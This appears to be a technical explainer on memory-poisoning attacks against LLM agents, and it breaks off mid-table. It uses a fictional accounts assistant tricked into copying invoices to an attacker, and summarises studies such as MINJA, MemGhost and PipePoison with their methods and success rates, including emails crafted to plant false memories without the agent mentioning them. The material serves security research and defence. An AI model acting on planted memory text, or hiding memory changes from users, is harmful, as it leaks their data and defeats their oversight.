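# Memory-retrieval poisoning in LLM agents: how retrieved memory can trigger privileged tool actions

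## Agent memory, privileged tools and what poisoning means

Memory poisoning is an attack in which an outsider gets an AI agent to store text that the agent later retrieves and acts on in the outsider's favour. The attack becomes serious when the agent also has tools that let it act outside the conversation, such as by sending email, making payments or changing files. Text stored one week can then cause a data leak or a fraudulent payment in a later week, even though the person using the agent at the time has done nothing unusual.

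### The agent loop

On its own, a large language model can only take in text and produce text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will work from. The context initially contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for example an email tool with a recipient, a subject and a body. The program executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, similarly describes an autonomous agent as working through multiple steps, using a language model for planning and a local memory, and operating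 its tools.

Many tools only read data, such as those that search a mailbox, open a document or look up an account. A privileged action is a tool call with consequences outside the conversation, such as sending a message, making a payment, deleting data, executing code or changing access. The danger often lies in the call's arguments rather than the choice of tool. For example, an agent uses the same email tool, under the same permission, to message a colleague or a stranger. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a technique that sends sensitive data out of an organisation in the parameters of a tool call that looks like ordinary work.

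A session is one continuous run or conversation of an agent. When it ends, the program discards the working context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls that context short-term memory and contrasts it with long-term memory, which stays in a persistent store so the agent can retrieve it across sessions. Recent models accept very long contexts, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a larger context window improves recall within a session without automatically carrying anything over to the next.

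### Kinds of long-term memory

Dash and colleagues define a memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the persistent store. W is the write function, which maps a context to an update of the store. R is the retrieval function, which maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. An outsider with no access to S can still influence it through W, because the context the agent writes from may contain the outsider's email or web page. R does not protect against this in the systems that Dash and colleagues describe, because agents there retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

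Dash and colleagues also sort memories by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. They regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it governs execution directly.

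Developers store these contents in several forms:

- A fact store behind a memory tool holds short statements, often in a separate database for each user. The model calls the tool to save a fact or to look one up.
- A vector store converts each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It returns the records whose numbers lie closest to those of the query. A question about payment terms can therefore bring up a record about invoices even if the two share no words.
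- A case bank keeps past tasks together with the approach and the outcome, so that the agent can imitate what worked.
- Plain memory files are ordinary text files of notes and preferences, which the agent program reads when it starts or when the model opens them.
- Compacted summaries arise when a conversation outgrows the context window or a session closes. The model condenses the history, and the program keeps the condensed version.

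A single agent may combine several of these, and some memories are not readable text. Lin and colleagues describe one system in which each update modifies a matrix of numbers, and another that saves the model's internal state after it has processed a user's profile. An auditor can delete a false line from a text file, but correcting a fact in a matrix requires evidence that links particular updates to what the system later recalls.

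### Two routes from the store to the context

A stored record has no effect until it enters the model's context. In tool-mediated retrieval, the model calls a memory tool, for instance with a search phrase, and the result comes back like any other tool result. The call is recorded in the tool-call log. In framework-side retrieval, the software around the model inserts records into the context without any tool call. It may load a memory file into the system prompt at the start of every session, or search a vector store with each user message and paste in the closest matches.

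The model receives the same text whether it retrieves a memory through a tool call or the framework retrieves it, but only the tool call appears in the tool-call log. An investigator who has only that log will miss retrieval by the framework.

Where the software inserts a record also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to put users' stored memories into the system prompt, where they had the same authority as trusted instructions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed them from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, after researchers at Cisco showed that attacker-controlled text could reach it.

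### An accounts assistant

The example throughout is a fictional agent, an accounts assistant used by a company's finance department. It has four tools: one reads the mailbox that receives suppliers' emails, one saves notes about each supplier, one searches those notes and one sends email. Only the last tool can carry data out of the company.

An attacker posing as a supplier sends the department an otherwise routine message saying that the company should copy invoices to an outside address. A clerk asks the assistant to go through the day's mail. The assistant reads the message, treats the invoice instruction as a useful billing detail and saves it as a note. The session ends without any harm.

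Three weeks later another clerk asks the assistant to send out the month's invoices. The assistant searches its notes on the supplier, finds the billing detail and adds the outside address to the message, so the attacker receives the invoices. The clerk made a legitimate request, and the assistant used a tool it had permission to use.

The set-up in this story matches the threat model of Dash and colleagues. Their attacker can only place text where the agent will come across it in normal operation. The attacker can't read or edit the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user, and doesn't know which model is running.

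### What memory adds to prompt injection

Prompt injection uses crafted input to make a language model do something its developer or user did not intend. An attacker can send this input to the model itself (direct injection) or put it in material the model will process, such as a document, web page or email (indirect injection). Dash and colleagues explain that the attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no structural boundary between them.

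The email to the accounts assistant is an indirect prompt injection. If the assistant kept no notes, the attack could work only if the passage was in the context during a session in which the assistant was also sending invoices. The clerk might then connect the odd recipient with the email that had just come in. Dash and colleagues note that an ordinary injection must be in the active context every time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning requires only one successful write.

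Memory thus puts the harmful text and the harmful action in different sessions, which removes most chances for someone to notice the attack. The second clerk never sees the email and may not know that the note exists. By then, a colleague may have archived or deleted the email. A filter that examines one exchange at a time has a similar limitation. As Lin and colleagues observe, the planting is over before the execution begins, so no single-turn check can cover both.

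Once an outsider's claim is copied from the mailbox into the notes, it also looks like the assistant's own information, unless the software has recorded where it came from (its provenance). Lin and colleagues add that harm can also come from several slightly biased memories, which together can shift an agent's behaviour well before any one of them would trip a safety filter.

The agent does not always take the privileged action itself. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that declares a supplier payment safe because it has "verified" the policy requirements, when a poisoned memory entry influenced the verification. A finance employee then approves the fraudulent payment, so the payment would not appear in the agent's tool log.

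### Three conditions and their product

For the attack on the accounts assistant to work, the assistant must store the note, bring it back in a later session and then act on it. Because an agent can only retrieve what it has stored, and can only act on a record that has reached its context, the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

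Dash and colleagues divide the attacker's task slightly differently, into triggering a write, controlling what the agent writes, and having the record retrieved so that it influences a future session. The formula combines the first two objectives and separates retrieval from action, because a retrieved note can be in the context without affecting what the agent does. The model may ignore it, or the task may not involve sending anything. If the agent has no tool that could do the harm, the last factor is zero.

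The following numbers are invented. Suppose the assistant stores the note in 40 per cent of attempts, retrieves a stored note in half of the later sessions about invoices and, when it does, adds the outside address 30 per cent of the time. The chance that a planted email leads to a leak in a given later session about invoices is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

That figure covers one later session, but a stored note can be retrieved in many. Under the same invented numbers, a note already in the store causes a leak with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in each invoice session. If ten such sessions follow and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. Multiplied by the 0.4 chance that the assistant stored the note, this gives roughly 0.32. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since an assistant that ignored a note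 once will often ignore it again under similar conditions, but repeated sessions still make a leak more likely.

For a single session, a defender who halves either the chance of a write or the chance of action reduces the chance of a successful attack to 3 per cent. Over ten sessions, halving the chance of a write reduces it from 32 to 16 per cent, while halving the chance of action reduces it only to about 22 per cent, because the note can trigger the action in any of the ten sessions but the attacker in this example has only one attempt at the write.

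Published success rates need care for the same reason. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's target text or a paraphrase of it, so their rate corresponds to P(written) alone. In *Hidden in Memory*, Lin and colleagues use a main protocol that separates successful writing from later use, and they warn that their conditional activation rate is not a rate for the whole attack. Multiplying a write rate from one study by an activation rate from another would not give a valid overall rate, because the agents, tasks and planted texts differ. The sections on writing, retrieval and action give the measured rates for each condition.

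### How OWASP and MITRE classify the threat

Two widely used security catalogues have entries for this attack. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as poisoned context or memory that steers an agent's future behaviour. One of his slides, marked as a release candidate, uses the older name "Memory & Context Injection".

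ASI06 covers more than the kind of memory poisoning in the accounts example. It includes the short-term context window, long-term stores, and the document collections used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches passages from a collection and adds them to the prompt. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, singled out the effect on behaviour "long after the initial interaction" and cited an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant.

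The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, lists the attack in ATLAS as AML.T0080, "AI Agent Context Poisoning". The entry dates from September 2025 and was one of 14 agent-focused additions that MITRE worked on with Zenity, which sells security for agents. MITRE defines the technique as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions, which persistently changes the agent's behaviour.

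The entry has two sub-techniques. "Memory" (AML.T0080.000) concerns changes that last across future chat sessions, and covers the note in the accounts assistant's store. "Thread" (AML.T0080.001) concerns malicious instructions that affect a conversation until the thread ends. A thread can still last longer than a working day and affect other people. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one participant's message influences how the agent later responds to everyone else. A separate MITRE entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), applies when an attacker leaves malicious content on the victim's system for an agent's tool to fetch. The supplier's email falls under AML.T0099 while it is only in the mailbox, and the case falls under AML.T0080 once the assistant has copied the passage into its notes.

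No single ATLAS entry covers the whole accounts example. The email is a prompt injection (AML.T0051), the stored note is memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000), and the copied invoice is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" (AML.T0086). A security team that tags this incident with only one of these codes will not record the connection between the note and the leak.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS rates the maturity of AML.T0080, the code for memory poisoning, as "Demonstrated" and that of AML.T0086 as "Realized", the higher grade. The lower grade for memory poisoning looks cautious, because Microsoft (2026) had already applied AML.T0080 in February to attempts by real companies to plant promotional instructions in AI assistants' memories.

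## How untrusted content is written into memory

Whether the accounts assistant saves the supplier's invoice instruction depends on what prompts it to write to its memory store and what determines the wording of the note. Dash and colleagues call these the trigger and the write authority, and use them to distinguish four channels into long-term memory. In one channel, which they call a direct write, an instruction supplies the text to save, while in the other three the model infers what to save.

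### The four write channels

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. A clerk might type the instruction, or it might be in a supplier's email that the agent is reading. Because the instruction specifies what to save, the agent saves it without judging whether it is worth keeping. If the agent mistakes a command in the email for one from the clerk, the saved note looks like the department's own preference, and nothing in it shows that it came from the supplier.

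An email can cause a memory write without containing a command if the system prompt already tells the agent to save information. Developers often include a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant or important, and the model applies it to whatever it reads. Both whether to save something and what to save depend on the model's judgement. The accounts assistant stored the billing detail this way, because a supplier's invoice preferences look like something a finance assistant should know. The saved note can also omit where a claim came from. In the email, someone calling himself a supplier asked for copies to be sent to an outside address, but the note may record only that copies go to that address.

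Agents also write to memory during compaction, when the model summarises everything in its context, including the clerk's messages, emails, tool results and earlier memories. The software starts compaction at a size limit or at the end of a session. The compaction prompt and the model's summarising determine what survives. An outsider can send a long document that pushes the context over the limit while the planted text is still in it, or repeat a claim in several places so that the model is likely to treat it as important. Because the summary condenses many messages into a few sentences, it loses any labels showing who sent which message unless the compaction prompt asks the model to keep them.

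Some agents also save the steps of a finished task in procedural memory as a reusable skill. They draw on the task's trace, which contains the model's steps, the tool results and any corrections from the user. The agent decides whether the trace is worth reusing, for instance because the workflow was new, because it recovered from an error or because the task succeeded. If one of the steps came from an untrusted file, the skill lists it alongside the steps that the user wanted, and the success of the whole task makes it seem trustworthy. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues point out that it treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions build on the planted step.

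### Nine weaknesses and six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable:

| Weakness | Where it lies | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Model | Explicit instruction |
| The model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from | Model | System prompt, compaction |
| The policy on what to save is vague | Prompt | System prompt |
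| The compaction prompt does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Prompt | Compaction |
| Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and the store | Software | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
| All sources share one context | Software | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
| Outside text can bring on compaction | Software | Compaction |
| Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it | Software | Experience to procedure |
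| Self-revision reinforces a planted step | Software | Experience to procedure |

Only two of the nine belong to the model. A better model might be less likely to mistake a supplier's command for a clerk's. But if the saving policy is vague and nothing checks content before it enters the memory store, the model could still save a plausible falsehood that contains no command.

The attacks fall into six classes:

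- Explicit command insertion puts an order to remember something into outside content.
- Conditional command insertion makes the order depend on a reply that the user is likely to give anyway, such as agreeing to a question.
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim, in the same or different words, so that it survives summarising.
- Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as useful knowledge.
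- False precedent insertion imitates the agent's own record of a task that went well.
- Skill-procedure insertion places a harmful step in a task that the agent is likely to turn into a skill.

Dash and colleagues call an attack strong-signal if a classifier could recognise its wording or structure in the raw input. In a weak-signal attack, the planted text looks like ordinary content, so a filter on incoming text has little to detect.

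### MPBench

To measure how often these attacks work, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. The tasks cover seven areas, including email, calendars, web browsing and running scripts. In each attack case, the agent encounters planted text while performing a task. After the session, a separate language model compares the records in the memory store with the instruction the attacker wanted to plant.

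A new session then begins with a related request from the user. The judging model checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction, either through a tool call or only in its answer. Dash and colleagues calculate this later effect only over cases where the write succeeded. They tested Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, both with default settings and the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw does not turn experience into skills, so one attack class does not apply to it.

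| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: written | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Policy-conformant fact | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
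| Skill procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Hermes saved planted text to memory about twice as often as OpenClaw did. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from their prompts and software. Dash and colleagues attribute it to Hermes's looser saving policy and to its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. The gap was widest for falsehoods presented as useful knowledge, which OpenClaw saved in 8.3 per cent of cases and Hermes in 64.5 per cent. OpenClaw saved false precedents more often than explicit commands.

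Multiplying an agent's two rates gives the share of all cases in which it saved the planted text and later acted on or repeated it. For conditional commands, this share is about 9 per cent on OpenClaw and about 70 per cent on Hermes, although their write rates are close. Hermes puts its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to find a note.

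These results come from a single model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the benchmark gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. The agent did not fetch the text with a tool. A real mailbox tool may give no such warning, so write rates in deployment could be higher.

### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory through ordinary queries

Dash and colleagues leave out agents whose users share one memory store. An attacker with an ordinary account on such an agent doesn't need to plant an email, because the agent saves the attacker's own conversations as records and later uses them for other people. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack of this kind called MINJA. The attacker can only send queries and read the answers, and can't edit the store directly or change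 anyone else's queries.

The agents in the experiments keep a case bank. Each record pairs a past query with the agent's reasoning, and the agent retrieves the records most similar to a new query as examples. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to return patient B's prescriptions whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and appends a false explanation that leads the agent to reason from A to B. The agent stores the exchange, and the attacker repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, while earlier poisoned records help sustain the faulty reasoning. Eventually the case bank contains an innocent-looking question about A with an answer that uses B's data. When a member of staff later asks about A, the agent may retrieve that record and copy its reasoning.

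The source of a harmful record is harder to trace with MINJA than with a planted email, because the agent itself wrote the harmful reasoning. A log of who asked each question would show a legitimate account asking about a patient. In the design Dong and colleagues describe, the agent also decides whether to keep a record based on feedback from the user, who in these exchanges is the attacker.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents. RAP, a shopping agent, ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products. EHRAgent, which writes code to query patient databases, ran on GPT-4 with two sets of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU. A question-answering agent the researchers built ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On average, 98.2 per cent of attempts to inject a malicious record succeeded, and the agents reproduced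 the malicious reasoning for 76.8 per cent of victims' queries.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original results, the injection success rate was above 95 per cent for every agent and dataset, but the attack success rate was above 70 per cent only on most datasets. Injection was therefore reliable in every setting tested, while its effect on the victim depended more on the task.

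### The re-test with legitimate records in the store

Sunil and colleagues suspected that the original tests were too favourable to the attacker, since a working system accumulates many legitimate records. They repeated the attack on a health-records agent with one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attacker's text, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the memory store started empty, the attacker sent two queries and the agent retrieved three records per question, the attack succeeded in 62 per cent of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9 per cent on Llama.

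They then put six legitimate records into the store, two of which concerned the targeted patient. Attack success fell to 6.7 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. The legitimate records could now displace the attacker's from the context, because the agent retrieved only the three stored queries that differed from the new question by the fewest single-character edits. A normal question contains only the targeted patient's number, so legitimate records about that patient tend to match it better than the attacker's queries, which also mention the other patient.

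Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made little difference, because the additional records were no closer to the victim's question. Retrieving more records helped the attacker. Success rose to 20 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and 13.3 per cent on Llama with five retrieved records, and to 38 and 27.3 per cent with ten.

The re-test is weaker evidence about what gets written to memory. On GPT-4o-mini, the reported injection rate fell from 100 to 26.7 per cent when the researchers added the legitimate records, and returned to 100 per cent when the agent retrieved ten records. The number of records an agent retrieves for a later question cannot change what it has already saved, so this rate must partly measure retrieval. Six legitimate records and four attack queries would also produce only about ten records, so retrieving ten would return almost the whole store. On Llama, the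 reported injection rate stayed above 93 per cent throughout. Sunil and colleagues suggest that Llama had the planted records but followed the correct examples instead.

One pair of patients and six prior records are a narrow basis for predicting results in a hospital, and several of the percentages do not correspond to a whole number of trials out of 50. Even so, the drop is large enough to make MINJA's headline rate of 76.8 per cent a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a store that already holds correct records on the same subject.

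### Writes through email and calendar invitations

An attacker without an account can reach the agent's memory only through content that the agent reads for its user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests this route with an attack called GhostWriter. The target is an office assistant that automatically processes each incoming email or calendar invitation and writes the result to memory. In one example, an email falsely says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address and later sends the attacker a message that the user meant for that colleague.

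Torres and colleagues adapted five existing memory systems to this setting: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. They ran each with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every agent started with memories of a simulated five-day working week, so the planted record had to compete with genuine contacts, deadlines and meetings. Across 16 scenarios, each repeated five times, the agents stored the planted content in about 98 per cent of cases. In about 60 per cent, it changed their behaviour when they later received a harmless request.

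The write rate is far above the 34.3 per cent that Dash and colleagues measured on OpenClaw, but much of the gap is due to differences in design. The memory systems that Torres and colleagues tested save something from nearly every interaction, so an attacker hardly has to persuade the agent to keep a message. When the researchers used a standard prompt-injection text instead of their own emails, the agents stored it about as often, but it took effect in later sessions in at most 16.7 per cent of cases. If an agent saves nearly everything, a high write rate is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular text is.

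Torres and colleagues also compared emails that give orders with descriptive emails, which state false facts or make polite requests. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85 per cent of the emails that gave orders but only 6 per cent of the descriptive ones. The supplier's routine message to the accounts assistant is descriptive in this sense.

### MemGhost: a single email without a visible trace

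An assistant often reveals a poisoned memory write by telling the user what it just saved. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a harder attack, in which one email must cause the agent to save a false memory, the agent's reply must not reveal the change, and the memory must influence a later session. The attacker has only one attempt and does not know which model the agent uses or what is already in its memory.

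They assume that users read the agent's replies but do not follow its tool calls or inspect its memory files. When the agent works in the background, it may not send a reply at all. For example, a user can schedule the agent to check the inbox every hour and send a notification only if something is urgent. If the agent reads the attacker's email during such a run and finds nothing urgent, it can update its memory without messaging the user.

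In the MemGhost attack, a language model writes emails that plant false memories in a personal agent. Researchers trained the model by running each draft through a local imitation of such an agent and scoring it highly if the agent stored the false memory without mentioning it. The scoring favoured writes to files that the agent loads in every session over notes that it would have to retrieve. It also rewarded entries that matched the tone and format of genuine ones, which makes them harder to spot in a later inspection.

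Zhang and colleagues built WhisperBench, a set of 108 cases that cover false facts and false preferences. In each case, a real mail server delivers the attacker's email among harmless ones, the agent processes the inbox, and a later session tests the effect with a natural request. In the 56 cases held out of training, the whole attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. MemGhost also worked on two other agents, Hermes Agent and NanoClaw, and with Mem0 as the memory system.

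The way Zhang and colleagues selected the cases probably raises these rates. They started with 200 candidates, wrote each false memory directly into OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases in which it changed the agent's behaviour as intended. This excluded false memories that the agent would have ignored even after saving them. The test therefore measures how often an email can plant a memory already known to work on one of the test agents, not how often an arbitrary falsehood would work.

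This selection also helps explain why MemGhost's result is so much higher than the OpenClaw figures from MPBench. The studies also used different models, and Dash and colleagues generated their texts from templates, whereas MemGhost was trained against a simulated agent. The 87.5 per cent figure is best read as evidence of what a prepared attacker can achieve under favourable conditions.

### What survives extraction and rewriting

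Many memory systems process conversations instead of storing them verbatim. Mem0 extracts what looks important and uses it to update existing records, while A-Mem has a language model produce tags and summaries. In the GhostWriter experiments, only Mem0 and ExpeL had write rates below 100 per cent, and both transform content before saving it.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) examines this effect in attacks that use a trigger, a phrase meant to retrieve the poisoned record when it appears in a later query. Such a record must contain both the trigger and the harmful content. The paper found that extraction can break the record by dropping the trigger because it seems irrelevant, splitting the trigger and the harmful content into separate records, or rewording the trigger so that later queries no longer match it. MINJA has a related problem because it depends on a chain of reasoning that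 extraction may shorten or break up.

Their own attack, also called MemPoison, avoids these losses by presenting the trigger and the harmful content as one connected statement. The trigger also resembles a name, because language models tend to preserve names when they rewrite text. Wang and colleagues compared it with other attacks on three agents, for personal, medical and financial questions. Each agent began with 2,000 harmless records. They tested verbatim storage alongside A-Mem, Mem0 and LangMem, a memory component for the LangChain framework. The ranges below cover the three agents:

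| Memory system | False statement without a trigger: stored | MINJA: stored | MINJA: attack success | MemPoison: stored | MemPoison: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim storage | 100% | 100% | 6–45% | 100% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 87–100% | 44–72% | 11–26% | 98–100% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 93–100% | 27–98% | 1–3% | 91–100% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 97–100% | 17–53% | 3–14% | 94–98% | 91–95% |

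MINJA's success rate here was at most 45 per cent even with verbatim storage, which supports Sunil and colleagues' finding that it works poorly when the memory store contains many legitimate records. The comparison may somewhat understate MINJA's effectiveness, because Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own attack and used a single poisoned record unless they specified otherwise. MemPoison's success rates apply only to queries that contain the trigger.

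Extraction offers little protection against ordinary falsehoods. All three extracting systems stored at least 87 per cent of the false statements that had no trigger, because those statements looked like information worth keeping. The accounts assistant's billing detail is this kind of statement. An extractor would have no reason to drop the outside address, which is the useful part of the message, but it might well drop the fact that the address came from an unsolicited email.

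## How a planted record comes to be retrieved

By the time the second clerk asks for the month's invoices, the accounts assistant may hold hundreds of notes, including the planted billing detail. The software usually can't fit them all into the context, so it retrieves only some. Many agents retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the request. Whether the planted note is among them depends on how the clerk words the request, how the note is worded and what else is in the store.

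### Similarity search

Retrieval by similarity has four steps:

1. When the agent saves a record, an embedding model converts the text into an embedding, or vector.
2. When a request arrives, the same model converts the request, or a search phrase that the agent has written, into another vector.
3. The software calculates how similar that vector is to each stored one.
4. It ranks the records by score and puts the k highest into the context, where k is a number the developer has set.

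The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q is the request's vector and m is the record's. To get q · m, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in m and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For q = (3, 4) and m = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For the same q and m = (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings are much longer than these, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which three of the studies below use, produces 1,536 numbers for each text.

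The score reflects how closely two texts are related. It contains no information about whether a record is true or who supplied it.

In a case bank, the search may not cover the harmful part of a record. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that compare a new request only with the past requests in the store and return the solutions saved with the best matches. A harmful solution therefore needs only an ordinary-looking request attached to it to be retrieved.

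### The planted note among other notes

Suppose the accounts assistant has six notes about a supplier called Harlow Paper, and k is 3. The table gives invented scores for two requests, one to send Harlow's invoices and one asking when its next delivery is due.

| Note | Invoice request | Delivery request |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's invoices go out on the last working day | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Copy Harlow's invoices to an outside address (planted) | 0.71 | 0.30 |
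| Harlow's payment terms are 30 days | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Harlow's contact is Priya in accounts | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Harlow delivers on Tuesdays | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Harlow's warehouse closes in August | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The planted note ranks second for the invoice request and enters the context. It ranks last for the delivery request and does not affect the assistant's answer.

Over the next few weeks, the clerks save two more notes. One says that Harlow wants its invoices as PDF files (0.76 for the invoice request), and the other says to put the order number on them (0.73). The three highest scores are now 0.78, 0.76 and 0.73, so the planted note falls to fourth place and stays out of the context. The new notes displace it because they are closer to the request and there are only three places. Neither contradicts it or mentions the outside address. If the developer raises k to 4, the planted note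 returns to the context.

An attacker can also raise a note's rank by rewording it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase planted memories to score higher against the requests an attacker would expect, without changing their meaning. In the example, a rise from 0.71 to 0.75 would return the planted note to third place.

### Exact keys, model selection and whole files

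Some memory tools store each record under a name, and the agent fetches it by that name. Leong (2026) tested a tool of this kind in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*. One call lists the names, and another returns the content stored under a given name. The tool doesn't score records, so harmless records can't push a planted one down a ranking. The agent chooses which records to fetch based on whether their names seem relevant.

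In Leong's test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent fetched a planted email rule in all 108 trials where the rule was only in the store. The conditions favoured the attacker because every request included an instruction to check memory for rules or policies, and the rule had a descriptive name. Leong did not test obscure names.

Other systems use a language model to help select records. Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph of people, things and the relations between them, has a model re-rank the search results. In Memora, a model decides whether to stop, follow links from the records it has found or search again. Links can bring in a planted record that did not match the request. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) traced one such case. Memora's search returned 12 facts, and the software added seven past sessions linked to them. One of those sessions, linked to a harmless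 fact, contained the planted text.

A third design loads a whole memory file at the start of every session, so a planted record in the file reaches the model whatever the user asks. This is why MemGhost's training favoured writes to such files. Letta, another memory system, combines this design with search by always supplying a set of "core" blocks and adding search results to them. The difficult step for an attacker with Letta is getting the planted text into a core block.

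### How often harmless records win

Leong measured retrieval competition directly by placing one poisoned record among 30 harmless ones and retrieving the top four by cosine similarity (k = 4). In one version of the test, the agent wrote its own search phrases for a search tool. In the other, the framework ran the search and inserted the results.

| Model | Agent searches | Framework searches |
|---|---|---|
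| GPT-4o | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The figures count the trials in which the results included the poisoned record. Leong attributes GPT-4o's 13 misses in 40 trials to competition from the harmless records. That can't be the whole explanation, because the framework searched the same 31 records and found the poisoned one every time. GPT-4o probably wrote search phrases that matched it less well, or sometimes did not search. The trials also repeated only 18 different scenarios, so 27 of 40 is a less precise estimate than it looks.

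An agent can still retrieve a planted record when its store holds far more than thirty records. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, tested their attack, PipePoison, with 100 to 3,000 harmless records and k = 5. PipePoison plants text in outside content that an agent may read. In the set-up where retrieval fell most, of the four tested, the planted record's retrieval rate dropped from 99 to 77 per cent as the number of harmless records grew. With 3,000 harmless records, the whole attack still succeeded in 59 to 69 per cent of cases.

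By contrast, when Sunil and colleagues re-tested MINJA, six legitimate records were enough to stop most attacks, because two of them closely matched the victim's question. PipePoison's texts had already been tested against a store full of related records. How closely the competing records match the request seems to matter more than how many there are.

Another test by Zang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used a retriever that gives older records less weight and let 100 further sessions pass. The attack succeeded in 57 to 66 per cent of cases when the new records were about other subjects, and in 49 to 59 per cent when they were about the same subject as the planted record.

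The number of retrieved records had a larger effect. PipePoison succeeded in 34 to 39 per cent of cases when the agent retrieved one record and in 67 to 73 per cent when it retrieved five. Retrieving more than five added little.

### Writing, retrieval and use measured separately

Zang and colleagues also compared PipePoison with six earlier attacks on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, all running GPT-5.4. They took 300 tasks from three public memory tests and put 1,000 harmless records in each store, including the correct answers. Without poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35 per cent of cases. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations, and its last column is the third divided by the first.

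| Attack | Written | Retrieved | Whole attack succeeded | Success among written cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% | 81% |
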